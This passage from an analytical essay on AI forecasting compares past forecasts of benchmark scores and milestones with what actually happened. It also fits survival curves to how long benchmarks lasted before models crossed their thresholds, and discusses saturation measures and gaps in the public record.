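Ord argues that individuals should account for this disagreement in their own forecasts, because it persists among very smart and informed people who have studied the question for years. Someone with a narrow range must think it unlikely that any of these peers sees the question more clearly, although between equals that should happen about half the time. The peers also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all of their evidence. Ord suggests that a reasonable approach would be to mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, three researchers with very different medians.

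If individual uncertainty and disagreement are independent, their variances add, and the survey figures give a combined standard deviation of about 1.3 for tasks. The 80% band then runs from 0.19 to 5.3 times the median, so its late end is 28 times its early end. That ratio is 12 for the clinical band and 33 for Ord's own range of 3 to 100 years.

The best objection is that most of the people who disagree aren't peers. The AI Futures Project argued this in its December post, though not in reply to Ord. It said that most experts don't seem to have thought much about forecasting AGI, cited the survey's large wording effects as evidence, and concluded that forecasters need to work out their own view. A median that doubles when the question changes probably doesn't reflect much hidden insight, so there is little reason to move towards it.

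This is a good reason to give the survey less weight, but it supports narrow ranges only for forecasters whose medians would stay about the same if the question were reworded. Nobody seems to have tested this for the specialists. The objection also doesn't explain why people who have thought about the subject for years disagree. Kokotajlo and Lifland built the same model and study the same data, yet in January 2026 their medians for AI that matches top experts were five and nine years away.

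New evidence has not brought the two forecasters closer together. In April the AI Futures Project reported that both medians had moved about a year and a half earlier, which kept the gap in years about the same but raised the ratio between the two waits from 1.8 to about 2.3. In August a reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that the ratio was still growing. Someone, apparently Lifland, replied that the ratio is a poor measure of how much a disagreement matters, since medians of one day and ten days would call for much the same actions. That is a fair point about planning, but a multiplicative band is defined by ratios, and the ratio between these two close colleagues' waits is now larger than the factor separating the median from the 75% point in the clinical rule.

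Forecasters who follow Ord's advice should say so, because anyone who later averages their forecasts would otherwise count the disagreement twice. Their wider ranges also offer limited protection against errors everyone shares. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

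## How tournament and panel forecasts of AI progress turned out

Forecasters can be wrong about what score AI will reach by a given date or about when it will reach a given score. Only an error in the date gives an outcome ratio directly, but most contests ask for scores because organisers can then settle every question on a preset date.

An error in a score forecast can be converted into an error in the date. Because the record score on a benchmark can't fall, a forecaster who gives a median record of 60% for the end of 2025 also gives the end of 2025 as the median date for reaching 60%. The milestone came early if the record on that day is above 60%, and is late if the record is lower. Calculating the exact outcome ratio requires the date when a model first reached 60%.

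Checking calibration doesn't require dates. Each forecast implies a probability that progress would be at least as fast as it turned out to be. If the forecasts are calibrated, about half of these probabilities will be below 50% and about a tenth below 10%. If most of them are low, progress has repeatedly been faster than forecasters expected.

### The first benchmark contests

In mid-2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted future scores on benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, the forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7% of the problems by June 2022, but it solved about 50%. Many of them had thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely.

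Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were much better. The result on MATH, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so progress was slightly slower than his median. The result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, fell at the 66th percentile, so progress was somewhat faster than his median.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

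An AI tournament on the public forecasting site Metaculus showed no such lean. The funder Open Philanthropy published an analysis of where each outcome fell in the crowd's forecast distribution. Across all questions, the positions were consistent with an even spread, as calibration requires. But *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a version of the same analysis, adds that when the crowd expected too much progress, it was usually far off. More than half of the results below the crowd's median were also below its 10th percentile, when only a fifth should have been. In terms of dates, most results that came later than the median forecast would also have come later than a late scenario set at that percentile.

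### The 2022 tournament

The largest test of superforecasters on AI so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI or other risks. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good written arguments. Forecasts for years after 2030 could not be scored soon, so the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would forecast.

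The tournament's forecasts became final on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so any outcome ratio measures time from that date. The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities for AI progress shown in the table. QuALITY is a reading test with long passages, and the last row refers to the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

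| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All eight probabilities are below 50%. Three of the four milestones came before the superforecasters' early case, and one came before the AI experts' early case. If the superforecasters' forecasts had been calibrated and the four outcomes independent, the chance of all four probabilities being 20.1% or lower would have been about one in 600. The outcomes weren't independent, so the true chance was higher, but this is still a poor result.

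Forecasters answered the Olympiad question with a year, so its outcome ratio can be calculated directly. AI reached gold 2.7 years after the forecasts were frozen. A quarter-to-three band would have contained that date only if the median was within about 10.9 years, or before roughly September 2033. For example, a median in mid-2030 gives an outcome ratio of 0.35 and a band that starts in October 2024, early enough to include the gold result. A median in mid-2035 gives a ratio of 0.21 and a band that starts in January 2026, half a year after the gold result.

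The participants' ranges were narrower than the clinical rule. Hadshar gives their forecasts of when a single AI system will be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a human), answer expert questions, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The nine AI experts who answered had a median of 2046 and a range from 2029 to 2100.

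Those 90% ranges run from 0.34 to 2.6 times the median for superforecasters and from 0.28 to 3.3 times for experts. Neither is wider than the clinical 80% band, although a 90% range should be wider than an 80% one. The log-logistic curve that matches the clinical rule's lower three multiples would give a 90% range of 0.16 to 6.4 times the median. So superforecasters had late medians for AI and narrow ranges around them, and either would have made them more likely to miss an early arrival.

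Participants expected too much of green technology, so their caution about AI did not extend to technology in general. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Moving every median earlier because of the AI results would have made these forecasts worse.

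Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so a good general forecasting record didn't guarantee a good median forecast for AI. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, because taking the median cancels errors in different directions, though not an error that most of the group shares.

### One-year forecasts in 2025

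People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, invited forecasts of year-end benchmark scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later analysed 421 people's answers. They were an unusual group, recruited mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

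The five benchmarks covered machine learning research (RE-Bench, where 1 matches a human expert baseline), software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), hacking competitions (Cybench), everyday computer use (OSWorld) and very hard mathematics (FrontierMath). The starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024. The outcome ratio in the last column is an estimate based on the assumption that scores rose steadily through the year.

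| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Approximate outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.8 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |

Four of the five milestones came early and one late, and all five ratios are within the clinical rule's typical range of a half to two. These ratios are rough, since scores jump whenever a company releases a model. Progress also tends to slow as scores near 100%. If we account for this slowdown by assuming that the odds of a correct answer grow steadily, the SWE-bench ratio rises to about 2.1 and the Cybench ratio falls to about 0.52.

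The two largest errors were on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and SWE-bench. Many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, and some thought Cybench was hard and didn't extrapolate its trend. On SWE-bench, respondents argued that companies were optimising for the benchmark and that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right and was puzzled that scores hadn't come closer to 90%.

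The FrontierMath median was accurate partly by luck. The median was about 30% too low among respondents who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered after it. Combining the two groups put the median almost exactly on the result. The benchmark's reported starting score also came from OpenAI's internal tests, while the final score came from Epoch AI's, which often give lower scores.

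Some respondents also gave 80% ranges. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained the result, and about 81% did overall. That is close to the 80% expected of well-calibrated ranges, but it is based on only five outcomes. The RE-Bench ranges, from 149 people, were all scored against a single result.

Forecasters did worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of their 80% ranges contained it. Revenue started the year at about $6.4 billion and grew almost fivefold, so at a steady growth rate it would have passed $16 billion in early August. The median forecast was therefore too low by a factor of about two, but only about five months too late, for an outcome ratio of about 0.6.

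Respondents who expected machines to outdo all workers by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others did. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference was well within chance. The survey's 2026 round covers a year that isn't over yet.

### Task lengths and a Millennium Prize problem

LEAP, the expert panel that also forecast general AI, has produced two of the most striking misses. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how long a software task, on METR's time-horizon measure, AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

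On 8 May METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median forecast had the milestone arriving more than eight months after the survey opened, but it arrived after 18 days, an outcome ratio of about 0.07. A band from a quarter of the median wait to three times it would have started in late June. The ratio slightly overstates the forecasters' error, because Anthropic had already given selected organisations the model in April. The forecasters were partly predicting when METR would measure an existing capability.

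The experts' and superforecasters' medians were only slightly further away, and companies have released much stronger models since. Panelists also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. At the 4.5-month doubling time that Lifland and Jurkovic used, a three-hour horizon in May would grow to eight hours by mid-November 2026. If progress has kept to that pace, all three medians overestimated the wait by a factor of more than four.

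The panel had also forecast when AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts in August and September 2025. Their median probabilities were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

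Experts who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Those who gave low probabilities pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years, and that a mathematics contest for teenagers is very different from a problem that can take up a whole career.

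In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Scientific American described it as only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. The announcement came 20 months after Hassabis's remark, so his timing was roughly right, though he was wrong about the company.

Linear interpolation between the experts' probabilities for 2030 and 2040 puts their median in mid-2038, almost 13 years after the survey. The solution came after one year, an outcome ratio of 0.08. That was earlier than the experts' own early case, the end of 2027, and earlier than a band from a quarter to three times the median wait, which would have started in late 2028.

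But in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the question resolves only after the Clay institute officially accepts a solution, and that the institute waits at least two years after publication. He therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030. The experts' 10% for 2027 suggests that many of them were forecasting when a solution would be found rather than when the institute would accept it.

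Official acceptance could come in late 2028 at the earliest, which would make the outcome ratio about 0.25. If the institute takes seven years, as it did with the first solved problem, the ratio would be about 0.6, well within the typical range. So the same proof could make the forecast badly wrong or fairly good, depending on which event the forecaster meant.

Who deserves credit is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after hearing about his unpublished work with a colleague. OpenAI denies this. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. The division of credit matters less for LEAP, whose question also counts substantial assistance from AI, than for *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*,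 which the user isinlor opened on Metaculus in 2020. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 38% in November 2025.

### Whether the errors lean early

The Olympiad and Navier–Stokes forecasts are the most dramatic cases, but they are weak evidence that forecasters generally predict milestones too late, since they can be scored now only because those milestones came early. Selecting for early outcomes can also make errors seem to grow with the forecast horizon, even if every forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because any 13-year forecast that resolves after one year has an outcome ratio of 1/13, or about 0.08.

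Questions that ask for a score on a fixed date avoid this problem, because they resolve whether progress is fast or slow. Forecasts on these questions still lean toward underestimating progress, but less so. Progress exceeded the median forecast on MATH in Steinhardt's first contest, on all three benchmarks in the 2022 tournament and on four of the five in the AI Digest survey. The Metaculus tournament showed no lean, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the medians of a 2016 survey of AI researchers about right overall.

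The lean toward slow progress also shows in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), where the average expert gave a 28% chance that AI in 2030 would be close to its 2025 level, with few improvements. Little more than a year later, most of that probability looks misplaced, because Navier–Stokes has been solved and METR's time horizon had already doubled by May.

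It is harder to tell whether errors grow the further ahead people forecast. The one-year medians from the AI Digest survey were much more accurate than the longer-range ones from the 2022 tournament, but they also came from different forecasters, who followed AI closely and had seen the surprises of 2022 to 2024. Within the Metaculus tournament, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those under a year ahead. And the forecast of METR's time horizon went badly wrong within weeks.

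Forecasters' knowledge of AI seems to affect their accuracy at least as much as how far ahead they look. Superforecasters had the largest errors in both Steinhardt's contests and the 2022 tournament, while AI experts made smaller errors in the same direction. By 2026 this difference had narrowed or reversed on some questions. For example, the date by which LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to do eight-hour tasks was two years earlier than the date its experts gave.

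### Why a wider band doesn't fix a biased median

Biased medians make AI forecasts unreliable, as they do doctors' forecasts. Suppose the clinical multiples are right but every median a forecaster gives is four times too long, so a milestone with a stated median of four years has a true median of one. Half of such milestones would arrive before the early case of one year.

The forecaster could react by lowering the early multiple from a quarter to a sixteenth. The band would then run from three months to 12 years, and only about a tenth of milestones would arrive before it. It would contain more than 80% of milestones, because almost none would arrive after 12 years. But the correct 80% band runs from three months to three years, so three-quarters of the widened band's length falls after year three, when only about one milestone in ten arrives.

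The widened band is ln 4, or 1.39, wider than the correct one on the log scale, which adds 1.39 to the forecaster's interval score penalty on every milestone. The median is still wrong, so anyone who plans around it will expect four years when one year is more realistic.

Random errors in the median call for a wider band. If a forecaster's medians are sometimes twice as long as they should be and sometimes half as long, outcomes are more spread out around the stated medians. If the errors mostly point one way, the first step is to correct the median, as with a doctor's bias. Here that means multiplying it by a typical past outcome ratio.

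Choosing a ratio is difficult. The geometric mean of the five approximate ratios from the AI Digest survey is about 0.93, which would shorten a four-year median by three or four months. The ratios range from 0.57 to 1.8 and come from one year of data, so even the direction of that correction is uncertain. A superforecaster with the 2022 group's views would need a much larger correction, but its size can't be estimated from the resolved questions alone, because the questions still open include the milestones that arrive late.

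Forecasters also adjust after a public miss, and they can overcorrect. After one bad round, Steinhardt's forecasts moved close to the results. After o3's surprising score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's analyst expected a record clearly above 50% by the end of 2025 and thought even 75% was reasonable. The result was 40.7%, so raising that forecast further to correct for the field's past underestimates of progress would have made it worse.

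## How long benchmarks have taken to fall

Forecasts of AI scores show how accurate people's medians are. We can measure the spread of arrival times without forecasts, using how long benchmarks have lasted. Nobody seems to have published a survival analysis of benchmark lifetimes, but the record of well-known benchmarks is short enough to analyse by hand.

The table covers twelve benchmarks as they stood at the end of February 2026. The threshold is the human baseline if a widely used one exists, and 90% otherwise. For the two ARC-AGI tests, it is 85%, the target their organiser, ARC Prize, had set for its main prize. A benchmark falls when a developer or tester first publishes a general-purpose model's score at or above the threshold, whatever software surrounds the model.

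| Benchmark | Subject | Release | Threshold | First crossing | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Abstract visual puzzles | Nov 2019 | 85% | Dec 2024 | 61 |
| MMLU | Academic multiple choice | Sep 2020 | 89.8% (experts) | Dec 2023 | 39 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Mar 2021 | 90% | Sep 2024 | 42 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | Oct 2021 | 90% | Mar 2023 | 17 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science | Nov 2023 | 81.2% (experts) | Dec 2024 | 13 |
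| MMMU | College questions with images | Nov 2023 | 88.6% (best expert) | Not yet | 27+ |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer use | Apr 2024 | 72.4% (people) | Dec 2025 | 20 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | Jun 2024 | 90% | Nov 2025 | 17 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | Aug 2024 | 90% | Not yet | 18+ |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | Nov 2024 | 90% | Not yet | 15+ |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | Jan 2025 | 90% | Not yet | 13+ |
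| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder abstract puzzles | Mar 2025 | 85% | Not yet | 11+ |

Most of the recent scores come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, and the older crossing dates come from developers' announcements. The release date of Humanity's Last Exam is the day Phan, Gatti and colleagues first posted their paper of the same name (2025).

Some of the entries are debatable. Stanford HAI put the best OSWorld score at 66.3%, about six points below the human baseline, but the year-end result in the AI Digest survey was 72.6%, just above it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) says GSM8K lasted about three years, until Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, although OpenAI had already reported 92% for GPT-4 17 months after the benchmark's release. Using the three-year figure in that row would lengthen the exponential estimate below by about two months.

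All twelve rows stop at the same date to avoid favouring the benchmarks that fell. Only crossings make news, so following each benchmark up to its latest headline would introduce that bias.

### Fitting three shapes

Seven of the twelve benchmarks fell, after a median of 20 months. That figure underestimates the time for all twelve because it leaves out the five that hadn't fallen. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure of one to two years for the climb from well below expert level to expert level or above. It has the same bias because it applies only "where crossings happen".

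The exponential model estimates the hazard by dividing the number of benchmarks that fell by the total time all the benchmarks lasted. The seven that fell lasted 209 months in total, and the other five had lasted 84 months in total so far. Seven divided by 293 months gives a hazard of 2.4% a month, which implies a median of 29 months.

The simplest way to fit the log-normal is to use the logarithms of the seven completed waits. Their mean corresponds to a median of 26 months, and their standard deviation is 0.54. To include the five benchmarks that have not fallen, we choose the curve that makes all twelve observations most probable, counting each of the five as a wait longer than the time observed so far. This raises the median to 29 months and lowers the standard deviation, σ, to 0.52. Fitting a Weibull the same way gives a median of 32 months and a shape parameter k of 2.2.

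The last column of the next table is the log-likelihood, which measures how probable each curve makes the record. Higher (less negative) is better, and a difference of 1 means one curve makes the record about 2.7 times as probable as the other. The last row uses a log-normal constrained to roughly the clinical rule's width.

| Curve | Median | 10% | 25% | 75% | 90% | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
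| Exponential | 29 months | 0.15 | 0.42 | 2.0 | 3.3 | −33.1 |
| Log-normal, σ = 0.52 | 29 months | 0.52 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 1.9 | −29.5 |
| Weibull, k = 2.2 | 32 months | 0.43 | 0.67 | 1.4 | 1.7 | −30.0 |
| Log-normal, σ = 1.03 | 35 months | 0.27 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.7 | −32.0 |

The exponential fits worst, even allowing for the extra parameter in the other two shapes. Under it, some benchmarks would be likely to fall almost at once, and none of these did. With a 29-month median, the chance that all twelve would last at least 11 months is only about 4%.

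Twelve cases are too few to distinguish the log-normal from the Weibull. The record is about 1.6 times as probable under the log-normal as under the Weibull, which is very weak evidence, and the two give nearly the same multiples. Both give a much narrower band than the clinical rule. The record is about 12 times less probable under a log-normal of the clinical width than under the best-fitting log-normal.

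That is fairly weak evidence against the clinical width. The record is reasonably compatible with any σ from about 0.33 to 0.93, which gives an early multiple of 0.3 to 0.65 and a late multiple of 1.5 to 3.3. A late case at three times the median is within the late range, but an early case at a quarter of the median is just outside the early range.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, standard in medicine, assumes no particular shape for the distribution of times. It starts with 100% of benchmarks surviving and, each time benchmarks fall, reduces that share by the fraction of still-standing benchmarks that fell. Here it drops to 55% at 20 months and stays there until 39 months, when it falls to 36%, so the median could be almost anywhere between 20 and 39 months.

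All of these calculations also wrongly treat the twelve benchmarks as independent. Three of the seven arrivals came between September and December 2024, from OpenAI's first two reasoning models, o1 and o3. The late end of the band depends on just three benchmarks, all released before mid-2021.

### Benchmarks missing from the table

Famous benchmarks are an unrepresentative sample. People keep testing models on them, and they are famous partly because models made progress. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), which covers 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision, gives an idea of the rest. Of its 1,318 language benchmarks with any reported result, only 661 have results from three or more dates. The others have too few results to date a crossing.

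A broader recent sample has a longer tail. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their models. They counted a benchmark as solved once any of those companies' models scored 80%. By that standard, 27 were solved and 25 were not, and 92% of the unsolved ones dated from 2024 or 2025.

Most unsolved benchmarks would be new even if benchmarks usually took a long time to solve, as long as companies kept adopting new ones, because new benchmarks have had little time to be solved. Their newness therefore doesn't show that every benchmark is solved within two years. Companies also tend to stop reporting a benchmark once they do well on it, as Deveci and Ataman observe, and choose new ones with room to improve.

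One of the two old benchmarks still unbeaten was ActivityNet, a video benchmark from 2015. None of the three companies had reached 80% on it in about ten years, more than four times the 29-month median. Under the fitted log-normal, a wait that long has about a 0.3% chance. The reason may be that these companies seldom tested on ActivityNet, but the long wait is still a reason to distrust a late multiple of 1.9.

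Results since February are a small test of the fit. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, so that benchmark fell within 20 months of its release. Under the log-normal, the chance of this was about 22%. FrontierMath came close to falling. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on its first three tiers in tests by Epoch AI, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

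### When does a benchmark fall?

ARC-AGI-3 is missing from the table because ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, after the cut-off. It consists of interactive environments that a player has to work out without instructions. People could solve all of them, and the best models at launch scored under 1%.

In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 for GPT-6.2 Astra, on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in two newsletters that month. With a threshold of 90%, ARC-AGI-3 fell after eight months if the adapted setup counts, but had not yet fallen if only the standard setup does.

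Counting the adapted run makes sense for judging whether AI can do the task at all, but not for comparing models under equal conditions. Whether it is counted greatly affects the calibration of the early case. Eight months is 0.28 times the fitted median, and the probability of an arrival that early was under 1% with the log-normal and a little over 10% with the clinical rule.

Adding ARC-AGI-3 to the twelve as an eight-month arrival raises σ to about 0.62 and widens the 80% band from 0.52–1.9 to about 0.45–2.2 times the median. Adding it as still standing changes almost nothing, since every benchmark in the table lasted at least eight months. (The first calculation is somewhat unfair, because it adds a late result only for a benchmark that made news.)

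The older rows have similar problems. Google's Gemini Ultra passed the expert baseline on MMLU by sampling 32 lines of reasoning for each question, but scored 83.7% with the usual prompt. OpenAI's o3 was unreleased when it passed both ARC-AGI-1 and GPQA Diamond in December 2024. Epoch AI lists o3's release as 16 April 2025, but by then other public models already beat the GPQA Diamond baseline, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March. Counting only public models would therefore delay the GPQA Diamond crossing by about three months at most.

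The test can change too. Epoch AI audited FrontierMath in 2026 and corrected errors in 42% of the problems. The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Fable 5's score of 87% is on the corrected version. An earlier forecast of when a model would reach 90% on the original is now about a test that Epoch AI has replaced.

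### Ceilings below 100%

Uncorrected errors in a benchmark's answer key limit how high a model can score. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of MMLU's answer keys are wrong, so a model that answered every question correctly would score about 93.5%. Models took 39 months to reach 90% on MMLU, but they might never reach 95% because of these errors, however capable they become.

That ceiling agrees well with the one from a curve fitted to the scores alone. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted three kinds of growth curve to the best score to date on each of five benchmarks: a straight line, a logistic (a symmetrical S) and a Gompertz (a lopsided S that approaches its ceiling more slowly than it left the floor). For MMLU, the logistic fitted best, with a ceiling of 94%.

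The table gives the Akaike information criterion for each fit, which falls as the fit gets closer to the data and rises with each extra parameter. Lower is better, and differences under about 2 mean little. HumanEval is a test of writing short programs.

| Benchmark | Record scores | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
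| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 |

Only two rows are informative. MATH scores rose in nearly a straight line, while GPQA Diamond scores clearly didn't, though the data aren't enough to tell which kind of S-curve they followed. The estimated ceilings are also unreliable. Krakauer estimated 104% for HumanEval, which is impossible, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, which is below the 93% that Stanford HAI reports for 2025.

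Unlike the survival fits, growth curves predict when one benchmark will reach a threshold, given its scores so far. They don't measure how much benchmarks differ. The predicted date is sensitive to the ceiling. On a logistic curve, the climb from the midpoint to 90% takes about 1.7 times as long with a ceiling of 92% as with a ceiling of 100%, because the last few points come where the curve is almost flat.

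In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) argues that no model, however large, can be fully reliable on tasks where the right answer depends partly on taste or on information missing from the question. Majumdar found that the top models' scores on most writing benchmarks had clustered well below the maximum, whereas in mathematics they clustered near 100%. A forecaster should therefore assign a higher probability to "never" for a 90% score on a writing test than for the same score on a mathematics test.

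### The study of 60 benchmarks

Majumdar borrowed the measure of bunching from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of the subject. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks between one month and nine and a half years old. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level the benchmark allows. In practice they take the best score so far as that level, so whether a benchmark counts as saturated depends almost entirely on how close the scores are.

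Their index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth best models divided by that gap's standard error. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. To stop huge test sets from dominating, they replace the number of questions in the standard error with its square root. A benchmark with 10,000 questions and scores around 90% therefore counts as highly saturated if its top five models are within about 2.5 points of each other. With the full number of questions, the limit would be a quarter of a point.

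By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them very highly. When Akhtar and colleagues varied the method, the ranking of benchmarks stayed fairly stable, but many benchmarks changed category. When they used the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five.

The share of benchmarks that were saturated was only somewhat higher among those over five years old (54.5%) than among those under two (42.9%), and the trend with age wasn't statistically significant. But in a regression with many other features, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

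Reading those two percentages as points on a cumulative curve of arrival times gives an implausibly wide spread. Suppose the two groups are typically one year and six years old. A log-normal through 42.9% at one year and 54.5% at six needs a σ of about 6, roughly 12 times the value fitted to the dated crossings. Its early case would be hours away and its late case thousands of years away.

The curve is absurd because Akhtar and colleagues checked different benchmarks at a single point in time and didn't follow any of them from release to saturation. For a saturated benchmark, their data shows only that it saturated sometime before the check. Saturation can also reverse, since one much better model can separate the leaders again. They mostly chose benchmarks that developers still used and that had current leaderboards, so older tests that saturated early and fell out of use are underrepresented.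 They call for leaderboard data that tracks benchmarks continuously.

Saturation also differs from reaching a threshold. By this measure, a benchmark is saturated if the top five models all score 40%, even though none of them has solved it. It isn't saturated if one model passes 90% while the next four are far behind.

### Gaps in the public record

Milestones on other measures of progress are no easier to date. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, planned to forecast capability milestones but audited the evidence instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a time horizon from METR, which leaves forecasters seven data points for predicting one from the other. None of the 35 systems with open weights had a METR measurement.

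Revising a test also makes scores harder to compare over time. METR revised its time-horizon tasks, and seven systems have scores on both versions. Costa found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A trend that doubled every seven months on the old tasks would therefore double about every 5.8 months on the new ones, and a forecaster could mistake the change of test for faster progress. The 2.3-fold estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from almost exactly 2-fold to 2.6-fold. Costa calculates that estimating such relationships precisely would take 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions.

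METR's programme also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. Costa doesn't fault METR for this, but 52 measurements from one set of tasks can all be wrong in the same direction.

The choice of tasks also affects when milestones are reached. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time. Someone who had set milestones at five, ten and 20 minutes would therefore have seen AI reach them in quick succession, and might then have expected horizons of one, two and four hours to arrive just as quickly. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human timings and relied on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

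### Chosen difficulty and changing pace

Survival analysis suits patients better than benchmarks because benchmark designers come close to choosing how long a benchmark will last. They look at what current models can do and write questions just beyond that.

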